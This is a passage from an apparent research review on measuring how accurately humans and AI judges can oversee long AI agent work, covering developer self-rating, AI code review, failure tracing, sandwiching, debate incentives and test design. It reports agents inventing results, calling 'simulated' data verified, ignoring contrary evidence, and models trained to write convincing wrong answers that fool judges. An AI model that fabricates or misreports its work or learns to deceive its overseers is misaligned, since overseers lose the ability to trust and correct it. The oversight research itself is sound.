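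Conference decisions would be a poor standard for judging an automated reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. An automated reviewer could therefore disagree with one committee about a quarter of the time and still be as good as either committee.

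### Developers rating their own models' work

AI developers also judge long AI work inside their own companies, where outsiders can rarely see it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads, under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar example. An earlier Anthropic post on AI systems that help build their successors cites Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model.

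A model can rate far more work than a company's staff could, but it may misunderstand the same things as the model that did the work. The low figure for February limits how often the rater could have wrongly credited Claude with leading work that people led. If it had done so for 5% of that work, the index would have been close to 5% or higher that month. The error rate could still have been higher in August, when the work may have been longer or of a different kind.

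The experiment with the two research papers is a partial outside check on such claims. Its result is consistent with the index, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work under supervision and still fail to answer a research question alone. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

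Outside evaluators have had more access at OpenAI. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's unedited reasoning and received information about incidents inside the company. OpenAI had to approve the published account and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Neither study had outsiders regrade a sample of the internal work that a developer had rated itself.

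### More code than people can review

A simpler problem at many software companies is that AI tools produce work faster than people can check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

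The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each person therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the company moved much of the checking to AI reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
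| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, but these made up a much smaller share of all changes than before.

The available measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to propose a new feature in the same part of the code as a bug fix, so there was no sign of a surge in repairs. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

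It is much weaker evidence that the automated reviews were accurate. Reversals and quick fixes reveal faults that somebody notices soon, but they can miss security problems or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Growth in the total number of changes also lowers the share that are reversals. The researchers estimated the effect of AI on output by comparing developers who had started using it with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. They had no similar comparison for automated review, because they could only follow its spread across the company as a whole.

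AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merging, and received about 9% more human comments. This comparison controls for the author, the month and the size of the change, but the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the data don't record.

Reviewers ran short of time even though they didn't have to judge any very long piece of work. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which is still fairly small. The company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending for coding tools, so its experience may not be typical. But a company whose agents work for days could face the same shortage, and each item would also take its reviewers longer to understand.

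### Where to look in a long run

If people can check only part of a long run, it matters where its errors enter. Wang and colleagues traced failed runs and found that the first fault usually came long before its visible effect. They cite another study that found the same pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents. In 42% of their own 95 failed runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out.

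Agents acted on evidence against the error in only seven of the 68 runs that contained it. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem often wasn't enough to fix it. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

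Wang and colleagues also asked which checks could have detected each fault and corrected what the fault affected. More than one check could apply to the same run.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits from the start | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual files or websites before acting | 43% |
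| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These figures are estimates by the AI model that annotated the runs, and the researchers didn't rerun any task with a check in place. The study also includes only failed runs, so it gives no false alarm rate to go with the 74%. An overseer would need that rate before relying on a judge that flags contradictions, because successful runs may contain just as many that turn out to be harmless, and flagging all of them would stop a lot of good work.

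In the research on the two unpublished papers, the main agent had instructions to verify what its helper agents reported. It caught all five of the false or invented results that Kirgis and colleagues later found in the logs, and none of them reached the final papers. That count excludes any false result that both the agent and the researchers missed.

Even the record of why a run failed can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 longer runs from one of their collections and found that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. People had earlier labelled each failed run with the agent they thought responsible. In 21 of the 25, they named an agent other than the one that had crashed. Their labels had no category for an answer that came from the software.

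## How to measure accuracy at different task lengths

To measure accuracy directly, researchers could give judges work that took anywhere from minutes to days, have them judge some of it with AI help and some without, and compare their verdicts with reliable reference verdicts. Researchers have tried most parts of this test, but separately and mostly on short work.

### Non-experts scored against experts

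In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It requires a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who score the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature.

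*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it works, and then experts grade it. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because experts won't be able to grade the result once models outperform them.

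In their own, simpler experiment, participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from a collection called MMLU. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a QuALITY story. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
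| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. The share of the gap closed is a useful measure for long tasks because experts also become less accurate as work gets longer.

The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. In each group of five, Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person who had done better alone than the model did. Sandwiching requires a gap between people and model, but the exclusions left fewer chances to see the help fail. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence,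 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

In an online discussion of Cotra's proposal, a critic compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law usually gets a better contract than the two together. The critic thought it 80% likely that a solution that works across different fields would take major conceptual progress.

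### Whether honesty pays

A judge can be accurate without giving an AI system any reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the system says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. This judge would therefore be over 90% accurate, but would believe the model just as readily if it started lying.

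Their alternative, the agent score difference, comes from running an oversight method twice on each question. In one run the AI system argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for a false one. If p_true and p_false are the probabilities that the judge gives to the answer the system is defending in each run, then

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false.

If the judge believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. The trusting judge gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is 0. A negative value means the judge rewards lying more than honesty. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so the difference indicates whether training would push the system toward honesty or lying, whereas accuracy depends on how honest the system already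 is.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. They used a version based on squared errors, with a maximum score of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and a single argument with no opponent scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the agent, scored 0.28 to 0.37. A judge who ignored the agent scored 1.24, so debate improved the incentive for honesty only slightly.

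The lying agent in these runs was a model instructed to defend a wrong answer. A model trained to deceive this judge might do much better. The average can also hide rare but severe failures. If honesty scores 1.4 higher than lying on 99 tasks, and lying scores higher by the maximum of 2 on one task, honesty's average advantage is still 1.37. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the worst cases. For long work, a test could calculate the score difference separately at each task length, for example by having an agent defend sound and faulty versions of the same eight-hour project.

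### A test from minutes to days

The test could use tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, one hour, eight hours and 40 hours. At each length, half of the submissions would be sound and half faulty, so a judge who approved everything would score 50%.

In ordinary agent work, the proportion of successful runs can vary with length. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, success became less common as runs got longer. On such data, a judge who marked every long transcript as a failure would seem to become more accurate as length increased, without understanding any of the work.

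Judging time has to vary separately from task length. One group of judges could get an hour for every task, and another a quarter of the task's length. An hour is ample for a 15-minute task but very little for a 40-hour one, so the first group's accuracy will fall partly because its time is fixed. The second group would get ten hours for a 40-hour task. If its accuracy also fell as tasks got longer, giving judges time in proportion to task length would not be enough to keep them accurate.

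Each person should judge some tasks with help and different tasks without it, because they would remember a task they had already judged. Half of the people should start with help and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Bowman and colleagues' participants all answered the assisted questions first, so practice could only have made the help look less useful than it was.

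Judges should also say what is wrong with the work they reject. A judge who finds the real fault in 40% of faulty work and flips a coin on the rest will reject 70% of it on average, so the rejection rate overstates how often the judge understood the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments have neglected this distinction. They built five sets of long solutions, in fields including medicine and coding, in which experts marked the errors or confirmed that a solution was sound. These annotations let researchers check whether debaters and critics point out real flaws or win with specious objections.

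The two kinds of mistake also need separate scores. Lù and colleagues note that rejecting good work makes an agent look less capable and removes useful examples from its training data. Accepting bad work makes the agent look more capable and adds bad examples. An average of the two scores can't show which mistake matters more for a given use. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) adds a more practical measure. An AI checker picks the best of several attempts at a task, and the researchers compare its success rate with the rates from picking at random and from always picking a successful attempt when there is one.

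Finally, the test needs to include work from a model that has learned to get past the judges. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that judges can become much less accurate once a model has been trained on their approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the errors that remain after such training to be mostly ones that people miss. Each kind of help needs to be tested with work from a model trained against judges who have that help, because a model that has learned to fool unaided people hasn't necessarily learned to fool people with a critic.

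Jan Leike described a small trial of this part in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One model learned to write correct maths solutions, another learned to write wrong ones that looked correct, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate.

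### Where reference verdicts come from

A test of feedback accuracy is only as good as its reference verdicts. These can come from four sources, all of which get worse as tasks get longer.

| Source | Main strength | What goes wrong on long work |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the result | Cheap and consistent | Nobody can write checks for everything that matters |
| Faults planted on purpose | Researchers know what the fault is and where | The original work may already contain other faults |
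| Experts with ample time | Can judge work with no simple right answer | Slow and expensive, and the experts disagree |
| Outcomes observed later | Show what actually happened | Arrive late, and depend on luck and later events |

Programs can judge success accurately when it leaves a definite trace on a computer. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the exact state of the applications agreed with people on 113 tasks, and an AI judge that read the transcript and a selection of screenshots agreed on 95. But somebody has to decide in advance what the program should look for, which is much harder for three weeks of research than for a file that must contain five specific rows.

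Planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a good record of an agent's work and damages it in one of nine ways, such as by cutting it off halfway. A judge then compares the two versions, and the original is always the right choice.

That comparison remains useful for long work, but a verdict on the original alone does not, because the original may already be faulty. If each hour of work has a 5% chance of containing a serious unnoticed fault, 34% of eight-hour projects and 87% of 40-hour projects contain at least one before any are planted. A judge who rejects such an original would be right but would be marked wrong. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, and Leike warned that realistic ones are difficult to make. It is easy to change one number in a contract, but harder to imitate a misunderstanding of the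 client's business, which would affect hundreds of clauses.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to get expert answers on work that is hard to judge. Researchers can choose tasks that are easy for experts and hard for everyone else, which is the idea behind sandwiching. Or they can use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. Finished research is useful for long tasks because other people have already done the months of work. But it is a biased sample, because failed research is less likely to be published.

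Experts are a poor reference when their judgement has a consistent flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, so a panel of them would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

Outcomes can be used to correct expert judgments, but most contracts never reach a court, and those that do are not typical. A good contract can also fail because the market collapses. For some questions, such as whether an agent will harm someone, nobody should wait for the outcome.

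### A curve with a floor at chance

With verdicts at several lengths, researchers could fit a curve. A simple one is

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × logistic(a − b log₂ t),

where t is task length in minutes and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, the score for guessing when half of the work is sound. A higher a means better judgement at every length, and b sets how much is lost each time the task doubles in length.

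With invented values of 3 for a and 0.5 for b, accuracy stays at or above 80% for tasks of up to about 36 minutes. Help that raises a to 4 extends this to about 146 minutes.

| Task length | Accuracy without help (a = 3) | Accuracy with help (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 76% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 59% | 69% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 58% |

Raising a by 1 multiplies the range by 2^(1/b), which is 4 in this example. If accuracy fell more slowly, with b at 0.25, the same help would multiply the range by 16. With b at 1, it would only double the range. An experiment at only one task length can't measure b, so it can't show how much the help extends the range.

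The measured benefit also depends on task length. The same help adds 11 percentage points to accuracy on one-hour tasks and 5 points on 40-hour tasks. A study of very long tasks could find almost no improvement because the groups with and without help were both close to guessing.

Real judges can do worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues found that several AI judges fell below chance when they compared transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. People judging the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained were also wrong more often than right. Optimized work therefore needs a separate accuracy curve, with a floor that can fall below 50%.

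### How many judgements it takes

Suppose unaided judges are right 80% of the time at some length and assisted judges 90%. The usual estimate of how many independent judgements each condition needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The answer is about 200 judgements per condition.

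Using separate tasks in the two conditions requires 400 tasks. If each task takes eight hours and each reference verdict also takes an expert eight hours, the verdicts require 3,200 expert hours, which cost $640,000 at the $200 an hour in the earlier estimate. The same comparison on 40-hour tasks, with 40 hours per reference verdict, would take 16,000 expert hours and cost $3.2 million. These totals don't include the cost of producing the work, paying the judges or testing optimized work.

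Smaller differences take far more judgements to detect. In the invented example, telling 53% from 58% at 40 hours would take about 1,600 judgements per condition, so a small study can easily be inconclusive. Leike reported that people who had a critic's help were better on average at telling working code from faulty code, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

Having different judges assess each task with and without assistance halves the expert time to 1,600 hours. The reduction can be larger because some tasks are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. If the assisted and unassisted verdicts differed in correctness on only 15% of tasks, about 115 tasks, or 920 expert hours, would be enough.

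Asking many people to judge the same few tasks adds less information than it seems to, because people who judge the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten people judge each of 20 projects, giving 200 verdicts. If the correlation between verdicts on the same project were 0.3, those 200 would give about as much information as 54 independent verdicts.

Errors in the reference verdicts increase the number of judgements needed. If the reference is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judges, true accuracies of 80% and 90% appear as 74% and 82%, and each condition needs about 420 judgements instead of 200. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, they appear as 68% and 74%, and each condition needs about 900.

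Errors in the reference verdicts can make a judge seem less accurate on longer tasks when its accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time at every length. If the reference verdicts are 98% accurate for 15-minute tasks and 80% accurate for 40-hour tasks, the judge's measured accuracy falls from 88% to 74%. Researchers could estimate how often the reference verdicts are wrong by having two expert panels judge some of the same long projects, though this wouldn't reveal mistakes that both panels made.

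### What else changes with length

Longer tasks are often harder, include more decisions and leave longer records. A fall in accuracy could come from any of these.

Difficulty is hard to hold constant, because what is difficult for people may be easy for a model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from thousands of language models' results, using a logistic curve in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Human measures such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps predicted these estimates poorly. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. A test could therefore include easy and hard tasks at every length, and measure difficulty separately for people and AI systems.

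A long record can also make judging harder. Judges' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest transcripts in *AgentProcessBench*. Researchers can separate the effect of record length from that of task length by padding a transcript with useless steps. *BabelJudge* uses padding to measure how often a judge prefers the longer version.

Padding also matters for optimized work, which may be longer than ordinary work. In *VeriGate* (2026), a study of small models solving maths problems, wrong answers that earned high rewards were generally longer than other wrong answers. If judges did worse on such answers, researchers wouldn't know whether the optimization or the extra text was the cause.

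Longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in how many decisions they involve and how those decisions are linked. To test the effect of the links, a study could compare judges' accuracy on a bundle of eight unrelated one-hour tasks with their accuracy on one eight-hour project in which each hour depends on the last. Both contain eight hours of work and could have records of similar length, so if judges were much less accurate on the connected project, the dependence between its parts would be the likely reason.

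Tests should also vary where the fault occurs. Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier turns had gone well. A test that always put the fault in the last hour would measure this leniency as well as the effect of length.

### Extrapolating from short tasks

Small measurement errors become large prediction errors if researchers avoid the cost of long tasks by fitting the curve to short ones and extending it. In the invented example, unaided accuracy is 93% at 5 minutes and 87% at 15 minutes. If the measured figures were 92% and 88%, the same formula would predict 70% accuracy at eight hours instead of 59%, and the 80% range would be 76 minutes instead of 36. With 200 judgements at each length, random error alone could easily move each figure by one percentage point.

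Developers face a similar question when they train a model on short tasks and hope it will do well on long ones. Most current evidence concerns difficulty, which is not the same as length. Kordi and colleagues divided six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

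Earlier research was more hopeful. A 2024 study by Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues think such studies may have overestimated how well training on easy questions generalizes, partly because they used human ideas of difficulty and only two or three levels. Kordi and colleagues' own models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on example answers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning and also found that models trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones, though models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones.

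Training on hard tasks helps only if the feedback is accurate enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on maths problems with easy-to-verify answers and training on problems with hard-to-verify answers. When a language model judged the answers, the hard-to-verify problems led to a higher final score (43.4 vs 41.2). With conventional verifiers, the easy-to-verify problems led to a higher score (39.6 vs 35.7) because their rewards were more accurate.

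There is less evidence about how well judgement generalizes. Leike described experiments in which a small model labelled examples for a larger one. On ordinary language tasks, the larger model often became more accurate than the small one. When the task was to predict which response people would prefer, the larger model improved very little. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to giving feedback, so good results on the others may not carry over to overseers.

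Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task whose results they can't evaluate. Researchers can still test an extrapolation at lengths where experts remain reliable. They could fit the curve to tasks of up to one hour, publish a prediction for eight-hour tasks, and only then collect the experts' reference verdicts. If the prediction failed, they would have no reason to trust the curve at 40 hours. If it succeeded, they could test it at 40 hours next, as long as they could find experts to judge those tasks.
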